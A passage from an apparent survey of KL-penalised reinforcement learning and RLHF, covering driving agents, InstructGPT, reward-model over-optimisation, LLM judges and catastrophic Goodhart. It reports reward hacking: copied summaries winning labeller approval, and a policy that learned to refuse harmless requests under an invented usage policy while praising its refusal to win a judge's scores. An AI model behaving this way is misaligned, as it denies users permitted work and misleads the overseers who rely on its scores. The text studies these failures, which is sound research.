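| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
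| Self-play, 10 minutes of human data | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 9.5% |
| Imitation, 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions to a third, and more data hardly reduced them further. The remaining collisions were also milder, with 2.0 per cent involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3 per cent without human data. Cars trained with the penalty drove less hurriedly, taking 64 steps on average to finish a scene instead of 38, but they left the road more often than those trained without it.

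The policy cloned from 30 minutes of driving safely completed only 37 per cent of scenes among recorded road users, while the policy trained with a penalty for diverging from it safely completed 97 per cent. As with AlphaStar, a constant penalty didn't limit the learner to its reference's level of performance, probably because the penalty's weight was small relative to the rewards. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how training corrects the clone's mistakes.

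They also trained agents directly against the recorded drivers. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with recorded drivers, fewer than any agent in the table, but collided in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of scenes with copies of themselves. Recorded drivers never react, so an agent that trains only with them gets no practice with drivers who respond to what it does. The tests with recorded drivers share this weakness, and nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to real roads.

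*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger reference, a large imitation model that sees the whole scene. At each step the car earns a reward equal to a multiple of ln pi0(a|s), and a learner-first KL penalty in the loss pulls it towards the same model. On a measure of how closely simulated traffic matches human driving, the cars scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the imitation model. With the reference in place, removing the reward for reaching the destination did not hurt performance, so the reference conveyed part of the task as well as the manner of driving.

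*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy from one city to another where nobody has recorded demonstrations. It trains the policy by self-play on the new city's streets, using the original policy as the reference. A reference-first penalty preserves the original policy's usual actions but leaves room for changes that the new city requires.

All of these methods depend on what cloning captures about human play. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared people playing Hanabi with a clone trained on 1,700 human games. The clone learned the conventions that people share with other strong players, but it missed habits specific to people. Like people, it sometimes played a card that nobody had given a hint about, but it did so in different situations. A penalty for deviating from such a clone would teach an agent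 to take this risk at the wrong moments.

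## Language models trained on human feedback under a KL penalty

In Diplomacy and driving, the reward was correct but incomplete, and a policy cloned from people supplied what was missing. For a program that answers questions or writes summaries, designers can't write down even an incomplete reward, because no formula separates good answers from bad ones. Instead, they train a second network to learn a reward from people's comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues did with Atari games. Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises this learned reward, a proxy whose faults nobody knows in advance. In its classic form, it also subtracts a KL penalty for departing from a model that already writes well.

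A language model is a policy in the sense used above. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the network assigns a probability to every possible token.

### From demonstrations to a learned reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This is behavioural cloning, which language researchers call supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model became the reference policy, pi0.

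Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over a set of 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). For each pair of answers, its loss is

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 1 higher, the model gives a 73 per cent chance to the choice people made, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs.

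Finally, the supervised model was trained on the reward model's scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using 31,000 prompts that customers had submitted. Each episode consisted of one prompt and one answer. PPO raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and limits how far each update can move the policy.

Reward models predict human choices imperfectly, even for the people whose judgments they were trained on. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the training contractors 72 per cent of the time and those of other contractors 70 per cent of the time. Contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

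### A penalty on every token

During reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − beta × ln( pi(y|x) / pi0(y|x) )

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

ln( pi(y|x) / pi0(y|x) ) = sum over tokens y_t of ln( pi(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / pi0(y_t | x, earlier tokens) )

The learner can therefore receive the penalty token by token, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end. Suppose an answer has four tokens, to which the learner gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and the reference gives 0.25, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The four log ratios are 0.69, 0, −0.69 and 2.08, which add up to 2.08. With beta at 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.21. The third token raises the reward slightly because the learner gives it a lower probability than the reference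 does. Although the penalty can be negative for a single token, its average over the learner's own choices cannot.

The KL penalty here is a term in the reward, so the closed-form optimum given earlier applies, with the whole answer treated as a single action. Korbak and colleagues interpret that optimum as a Bayesian posterior.

### What the reference supplied in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had already used this formula with GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3. They credit the idea of the KL penalty to Jaques and colleagues. In two of their tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, either in a positive mood or with vivid description. People saw four continuations and picked the best. The reference was GPT-2 after some further training on books, rather than a model cloned from demonstrations of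 the task.

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It rewards variety, as an entropy bonus does. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. For the two style tasks, it is also part of the task definition, because the labellers judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy supplied grammar and relevance without a hand-written reward for either, much as a cloned policy supplied natural hand movements for Rajeswaran and colleagues' simulated robot.

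Labellers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for positive mood and 86 per cent for vivid description.

In a controlled version of the positive-mood task, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced people. Policies that moved further from the reference earned more reward, but their text became less natural. Because the reward was known, the researchers could also estimate the closed-form optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/beta). After training on 2 million continuations, the policies fell well short of this optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

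### Fixed and adaptive weights

Runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let beta vary to reach it. After each update, they computed

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new beta = beta × (1 + 0.1 × error)

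If the target is 10 nats and the policy's divergence is 15, the limit reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.2 and beta rises by 2 per cent. If the divergence is 9 nats, beta falls by 1 per cent. Beta can rise by at most 2 per cent per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for positive mood and 6 for vivid description. Continuations were 24 tokens long, so a target of 10 nats allowed about 0.4 nats per token.

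For summarization, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used fixed KL weights of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with rewards rescaled to a variance of 1 under the reference policy. These are weak penalties. If rewards under the reference followed a normal distribution, the optimal policy's KL divergence from it would be 1/(2 × beta²) nats, which is 50 nats at 0.1 and more than 500 at 0.03. Limiting the divergence to 10 nats would take a beta of about 0.22. Real rewards won't follow a normal distribution that far into the tail, and training usually stops before the optimum, but a KL target in nats is still easier to interpret than a weight.

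### Summaries that copied

On the summarisation tasks, the trained model learned to copy. Ziegler and colleagues started from both plain GPT-2 and GPT-2 after supervised training on human-written summaries, and trained each on 60,000 human labels.

| Start of reinforcement learning | Whole sentences copied, Reddit | Whole sentences copied, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
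|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on human summaries | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The starting policy largely determined whether the final model copied or paraphrased. Sentences copied from an article are usually true, while the paraphrasing model often swapped names or merged sentences incorrectly.

But labellers also preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones, 96 per cent of the time on Reddit posts. They liked the first three sentences of the post even more. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it was quick to do. The problem was in the human judgments, so a more accurate reward model would have reproduced it.

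The KL penalty did little to stop the copying, because plain GPT-2 already copied some of the time. On news articles, it repeated the article's first three words in 10.4 per cent of summaries, compared with 77.6 per cent for the trained model. Raising the frequency that far requires only 1.25 nats of divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.125, or an eighth of a standard deviation, when beta is 0.1.

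Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, again used Reddit posts. They started from a model trained on human summaries and collected labels in batches instead of continuously during training, which Ziegler and colleagues had found hard to supervise. The reward again included a KL penalty for departing from the supervised model. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 61 per cent of the time. The earlier copying model had a far higher win rate over reference summaries, so a win rate alone is weak evidence of quality.

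### A sign error that produced fluent text

While working on the positive-mood task, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals presumably cancelled out for that term. The model was then trained to produce the lowest-scoring text while staying close to ordinary English. Without the second reversal, the penalty would have become a bonus for moving away from natural language, which would usually produce gibberish.

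The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model quickly learned to write only such continuations, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. They suggest that any labeller should be able to halt a training run, as workers on Toyota's production lines can.

With the reward's sign reversed, the closed-form optimum is proportional to pi0(y|x) × exp( −r(x, y)/beta ). The reference has the same influence on this policy as on the intended one, so the text stays fluent even though it is optimised for the wrong goal. Without the penalty, the error would probably have produced nonsense that was easy to recognise as a failure.

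### Skills lost outside the training prompts

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

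Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at several public benchmarks, despite the KL penalty. It lost ground to GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by adding a third term to the objective:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − beta × ln( pi(y|x) / pi0(y|x) ) ] + gamma × average of ln pi(text) over pretraining text

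Here gamma is the weight of the new term, not a discount rate, and the pretraining text comes from GPT-3's original training data. Labellers liked the two versions' answers about equally. Unless stated otherwise, InstructGPT refers to the version with this term.

The new term is a cloning loss, so it penalises the learner for neglecting old abilities, which a learner-first KL penalty does only weakly.

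The two terms also cover different text. The KL penalty applies only to answers the learner writes to customer prompts. About 57 per cent of those prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and fewer than 3 per cent asked questions about a supplied passage, as in SQuAD. The penalty therefore did almost nothing to protect reading comprehension directly. Wołczyk and colleagues' NetHack agent lost its puzzle skills because of a similar gap in coverage.

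A heavier KL penalty could not have fully solved the problem either, at least where the supervised stage had already weakened some of GPT-3's original abilities. Even a very large beta only keeps the learner close to the supervised model, which has already lost some of that skill. Training on pretraining text can restore it because that text doesn't depend on the supervised model.

### A gold model in place of people

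Finding the point where a learned reward stops being useful requires comparing it with the true objective many times during training, and collecting human judgments each time is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then trained policies on a proxy's score and tracked the gold score, which they did not use as a reward.

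They used two ways to optimise against the proxy. One was PPO, with no KL penalty except in a separate experiment. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the starting policy follows directly from n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

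In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two simple formulas fit the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The score is zero at the starting policy. The constant a sets how fast the score rises, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The paper calls them alpha and beta, but this beta is unrelated to the penalty weight. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and its predictions held. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

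Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks when ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when ln d = a/b. An engineer therefore loses the whole gain by training to e times the best distance, or about 7.4 times the best KL divergence. The table uses illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5.

| KL divergence, nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
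| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

The peak is broad, so stopping a little early or late does small harm. Stopping very late destroys everything.

In reinforcement learning, larger proxy models had a smaller b and hardly changed a, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More training labels also helped, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL values in nats are comparable only between runs of the same method.

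### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a proxy misleads. If the proxy score is the true score plus random noise, picking high scores partly picks lucky noise. For noise that follows a bell curve, as the true scores do, the expected true gain is

proxy gain × Var(true score) / ( Var(true score) + Var(noise) )

When the noise varies as much as the true score, half of the apparent gain is real. But the true score still rises whenever the proxy does, so this kind of noise can't explain why the true score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

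One example from their best-of-n runs is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among a hundred was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, above the sponge. Scores on single questions are noisy, but the last result illustrates that the gold model is also imperfect. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

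### The penalty as a brake

In the separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the same policy with several KL penalty weights. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the weight. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the proxy score was more misleading with the penalty than without it.

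The KL penalty didn't raise the curve of gold score against KL divergence, but a larger reward model or more labels did.

The penalty can still matter a lot, because a policy without one keeps moving along the curve. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By their formula, if the gold score peaks after 1,000 steps, the whole gain is lost after about 2,700. A sufficiently strong penalty instead stops the policy at some distance, and further training does little more harm.

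An engineer could get the same result by stopping training at the right moment, but would have to know when that is. With a KL penalty, the outcome depends less on the length of the run, and an adaptive weight lets the engineer choose the distance from the reference policy directly. Finding the best distance still requires testing policies at several distances with fresh human judgments.

Gao and colleagues say they have seen evidence that the result is particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO itself also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This slowed the growth of the divergence and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

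Collecting new labels during training addresses the problem more directly. If the reward model is retrained k times and the constants don't change, their formula gives a gain of b × d × ln k. With the table's values at the peak, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.36 to 3.24. The assumptions are strong, and the formula must fail for large k, but the direction of the effect agrees with the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, where exploits persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

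### Training without a separate reward model

The closed form also makes it possible to skip the reward model. Its constant Z is the same for two answers to one prompt, so the difference between their rewards is

beta × [ ln( pi(y_w|x)/pi0(y_w|x) ) − ln( pi(y_l|x)/pi0(y_l|x) ) ]

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this difference into the loss for human comparisons and trains the policy directly on that loss. The formula still includes the reference policy and beta, but the method uses no separately trained reward model or reinforcement learning.

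Over-optimisation still occurs in methods of this kind, as Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024. The policy's log ratio to the reference serves as the reward model, and it is trained on a limited set of comparisons, just as a separate network would be.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model instead of a reward model to judge answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with current models. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce its scores. The researchers then trained policies for up to 1,200 steps on a small judge's scores.

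Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Policies trained with the immediate scorers mostly reached their judge's top score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, as larger proxies had in the earlier study.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a KL penalty would prevent the fall in gold score. They used the largest judge of this type and a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the policies over-optimised in much the same way as the one without a penalty. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier finding. The result is worse in one respect, because the penalty at least slowed optimisation in Gao and colleagues' runs, whereas here it didn't keep the gold score from collapsing.

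The training method may explain part of the difference. Their algorithm, GRPO, adds the penalty to the loss rather than the reward, and rescales the scores within each group of eight answers to a standard deviation of 1. If a policy's answers score nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rescaling multiplies the differences between them by ten. This has the same effect as dividing beta by ten, so the effect of a fixed weight can weaken as training goes on. A much larger weight would eventually hold the policy back, but it might also prevent most of the improvement.

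A penalty can still have benefits that a gold score doesn't measure, such as the variety it preserved in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' toy problem.

Liu and colleagues found that a policy could still exploit judges that reasoned before scoring, even though the gold score kept rising with the training score and the problem seemed solved. When they read the answers, they saw that the Llama-based policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that writing essays was against the rules. The gold judge gave this answer high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy beat the baseline model about 90 per cent of the time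 and ranked above several far stronger models.

The original Llama model would almost never write such an answer, so a learner-first penalty should be strongest here. But the weights in the sweep were small relative to the judge's nine-point scale. Under a reward-term penalty with beta at 0.1, each extra point offsets 10 more nats of divergence, enough to make two answers equally likely when one had been 22,000 times less likely than the other. Liu and colleagues ran their sweep only with a judge that scored immediately, so it is unknown whether a heavier penalty would have stopped the invented refusals.

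## Small divergence from the reference policy with bad outcomes

Gao and colleagues found that the true score fell only after a policy had moved some distance from its reference, but work published in 2024 gives three reasons to doubt that a small KL divergence keeps a policy safe. The reward may contain rare but enormous errors, small changes in a policy's actions may lead it into very different states, and a policy close to a reference that imitates people may still do things those people would never do.

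### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as a sum:

proxy reward = true value + error

The result of training depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error larger than x shrinks as x grows. A tail is light if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as exp(−x) or exp(−x/100), as it does for the bell curve. A tail is heavy if the probability falls more slowly than every exponential, so that extreme values are rare but not negligible, as with financial returns.

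Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference policy have a heavy tail, some policy earns an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the reference is as small as you like. The proof builds such a policy. For a reference with zero average reward and a high threshold t, let q be the reference's total probability of outputs that score above t. The new policy raises this probability to c/t, where c is any fixed number, and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs so that the total remains 1.

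The high-scoring outputs each earn more than t and appear with probability c/t, so they add at least c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln( (c/t)/q )

which is at most (c/t) × (−ln q). If the tail is exponential, with q = exp(−t), then −ln q equals t and this limit is c, however high the threshold. For a bell curve, −ln q grows like the square of t, so a higher threshold only makes things worse. But if the tail is heavy, −ln q grows more slowly than t. The divergence then shrinks to zero as t rises, while the average reward stays at c or above.

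Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, for which q is about 1.1/t³. They raise the probability of scores above t to 1/t^0.8, so the average reward grows as the divergence falls. The table lists some values, and its last column shows the smallest divergence that would give the same average reward if scores followed a normal distribution with the same variance.

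| Threshold t | Outputs above t | Average reward | KL from the reference, nats | KL needed with a bell curve, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 15 |
| 1 million | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.00046 | 94 |
| 100 million | 0.00004% | 60 | 0.000016 | 590 |

The policy in the last row behaves like the reference except in about one output in 2.5 million, so its users would notice no improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that if the true value has a light tail, its average can't rise much when the divergence is tiny.

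Increasing the penalty coefficient beta doesn't help, because the reward rises as the penalty falls. The closed-form optimum is also undefined when the reward has a heavy tail. Its normalizing constant Z is the average of exp(r/beta) under the reference policy, which is then infinite for every beta.

The argument carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model can produce any distribution over texts by adjusting its token probabilities. A model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum. The theorem is still a reasonable approximation if that maximum is very large and high scores below it become rare only gradually.

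### Light tails and independent errors

The result is much better when the true value and the error both have light tails and are independent of each other. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as beta falls towards zero. Gao and colleagues' formula for random noise is a special case of the same idea, in which part of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value.

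Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They give an example of how little dependence is needed to cause a bad outcome. Suppose the true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For outputs with a true value between −1 and 1, the proxy adds a light-tailed error that averages zero but varies more widely than the true value. For all other outputs, the proxy is exactly right. An output with a very high proxy score then almost certainly has a true value between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, so selecting for the proxy can never raise the average true value above about 1.

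To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested two public ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also gave the larger model, Starling, 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. Most of the score distributions were close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a real reference policy.

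Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring texts with a method that attackers use to get past a model's safeguards. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its probability under Llama was about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced it once in a hundred answers would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and gain about 0.02 in reward. They therefore found no exploit of Starling with divergence nearly as low as those in the table, although the search covered only a small part of the possible texts.

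The tails look light, so heavy tails probably don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value depend on each other, perhaps because high-error answers activate reward model features that people dislike. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked.

Kwa and colleagues don't expect catastrophic Goodhart to be the usual result of training with a fixed penalty weight. Their proof uses one of many families of high-scoring policies, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive weight does. With the divergence fixed, a policy can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme, and it can offset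 the divergence they add by letting its other answers get worse.

### Bounding the reward

The simplest reply is to limit the reward. If every reward lies in a range of width B, a standard inequality guarantees that no policy can raise its average reward by more than

B × sqrt( KL/2 )

When reward is bounded, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change expected reward by at most a tenth of its range. A small divergence therefore guarantees a small change in expected reward, and the construction in the proof fails.

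Kwa and colleagues accept this remedy but note that some true objectives are also heavy-tailed. A share-trading program, for example, should account for huge gains and losses, but capping its reward removes the incentive to do so. Clipping scores had a similar effect on DQN in Atari games.

Bounding the reward also does not prevent exploits at moderate divergence. The cleaning robot's reward never exceeds 2, but the robot still covers its sensor when the penalty is weak. Liu and colleagues used judges that scored answers from 0 to 9, and policies still learned to exploit the judges.

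### How small changes in action add up

The second problem arises even if the reward has no extreme values. A KL penalty on actions compares the learner with the reference in each state the learner visits, but it doesn't compare which states the two policies reach.

Suppose a machine starts out working, and at each step the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake that breaks it permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine spends 50 per cent of its discounted time broken. A learner whose proxy reward mistakenly favours the broken state doubles the chance of a mistake to 2 per cent. Its divergence from the reference is only 0.004 nats per step, but the machine now spends 66 per cent of its discounted time broken. If the discount factor is 0.999 and the two chances are 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the divergence falls to 0.0004 nats per step, but the time spent broken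 is almost the same. The penalty applies only while the machine still works, but the learner collects the mistaken reward at every step after it breaks.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on an example like this one to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. For any divergence in a broad family, and any way of scaling it, the paper constructs an environment where some policy scores higher than the reference on the penalised objective but lower on the true reward.

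They propose to penalise the difference between occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of its discounted time that it spends in each state taking each action:

mu(s, a) = (1 − gamma) × average of the sum over steps t of gamma^t × (1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, otherwise 0)

These shares add up to one, and a policy's average reward is the sum of mu(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward under any reward function, including the unknown true one.

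### A guarantee that depends on the proxy's correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. By their definition, training has gone wrong if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

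Let rho be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference in standard deviations of each reward under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/rho) × [ proxy gain − sqrt( (1 − rho²) × chi² ) ]

Here chi² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (learner's occupancy / reference's occupancy) − 1 over the learner's visits. If the correlation is 0.6 and chi² is 0.25, the square root is 0.4, so the true reward must rise if the proxy gains more than 0.4 standard deviations. The proxy can gain at most 0.5 standard deviations at this divergence, so the largest guaranteed true gain is 0.17 standard deviations. The guarantee is modest, and in some environments no policy can make the right-hand side positive. But an engineer can estimate every term except the correlation without knowing the true reward.

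The chi-squared divergence also penalizes visits to rare states more heavily than KL does. If the learner visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference, each visit adds 6.9 to a KL penalty and 999 to a chi-squared one. A chi-squared penalty closes the heavy-tail loophole as long as the rewards have a finite variance, because the gain in reward can't exceed their standard deviation times the square root of chi². Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on occupancy measures doesn't have this advantage. The policy in the first row of the earlier table has a KL divergence of 0.23 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 570.

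No formula gives the occupancy measure of a neural network policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the reference's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, which they turn into a reward penalty. The method needs fresh experience from both the reference and the learner, so it takes more work than a penalty on actions.

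### Penalties on actions and on occupancy in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments where training on the proxy alone ends badly:

- **Traffic control.** A few autonomous cars drive among simulated people. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short journeys. Trained on the proxy alone, the cars block an on-ramp, so that traffic on the highway flows freely and the cars on the ramp never arrive.
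- **Pandemic mitigation.** The policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose monitoring.** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.
- **Tomato gridworld.** A robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered to the proxy.
- **Language model.** A small reward model is the proxy and a larger one plays the part of the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

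The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty weight. The occupancy columns cover states and actions together.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
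| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions | Not run |

Penalties on actions prevented disaster in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose environments they brought no real gain over the reference policy. In the glucose simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Its actions look almost identical to the reference's, but over an episode of 5,760 steps the patient's glucose still drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures this drift directly, and the policy trained with it closed most of the gap to one trained on the true reward.

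In the tomato gridworld, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy beat training on the true reward. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions helped less in traffic control, where the action penalties already worked well, and in the pandemic environment, where the best policies still scored far below those trained on the true reward. Penalizing state occupancy alone gave less consistent results. The chi-squared version hardly beat the reference policy in traffic control, while the KL version gave the best pandemic result of any penalty (−10.24). Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't do. Their occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than the action penalties, so choosing a weight without the true reward would be less risky with them.

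The two kinds of penalty are equal for a language model that writes a single answer. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the model can't reach a familiar text through unfamiliar choices, or an unfamiliar text through familiar ones. The penalties generally differ once the model's environment responds unpredictably, and Laidlaw and colleagues expected this to happen when developers trained agents on long conversations or with tools.

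### A reference that only predicts a trusted person

The reference policy is usually a clone of a person's behavior. Cloning lowers KL(person || clone), and the penalty limits KL(learner || clone). Neither limits KL(learner || person), which a cautious designer would want to keep small.

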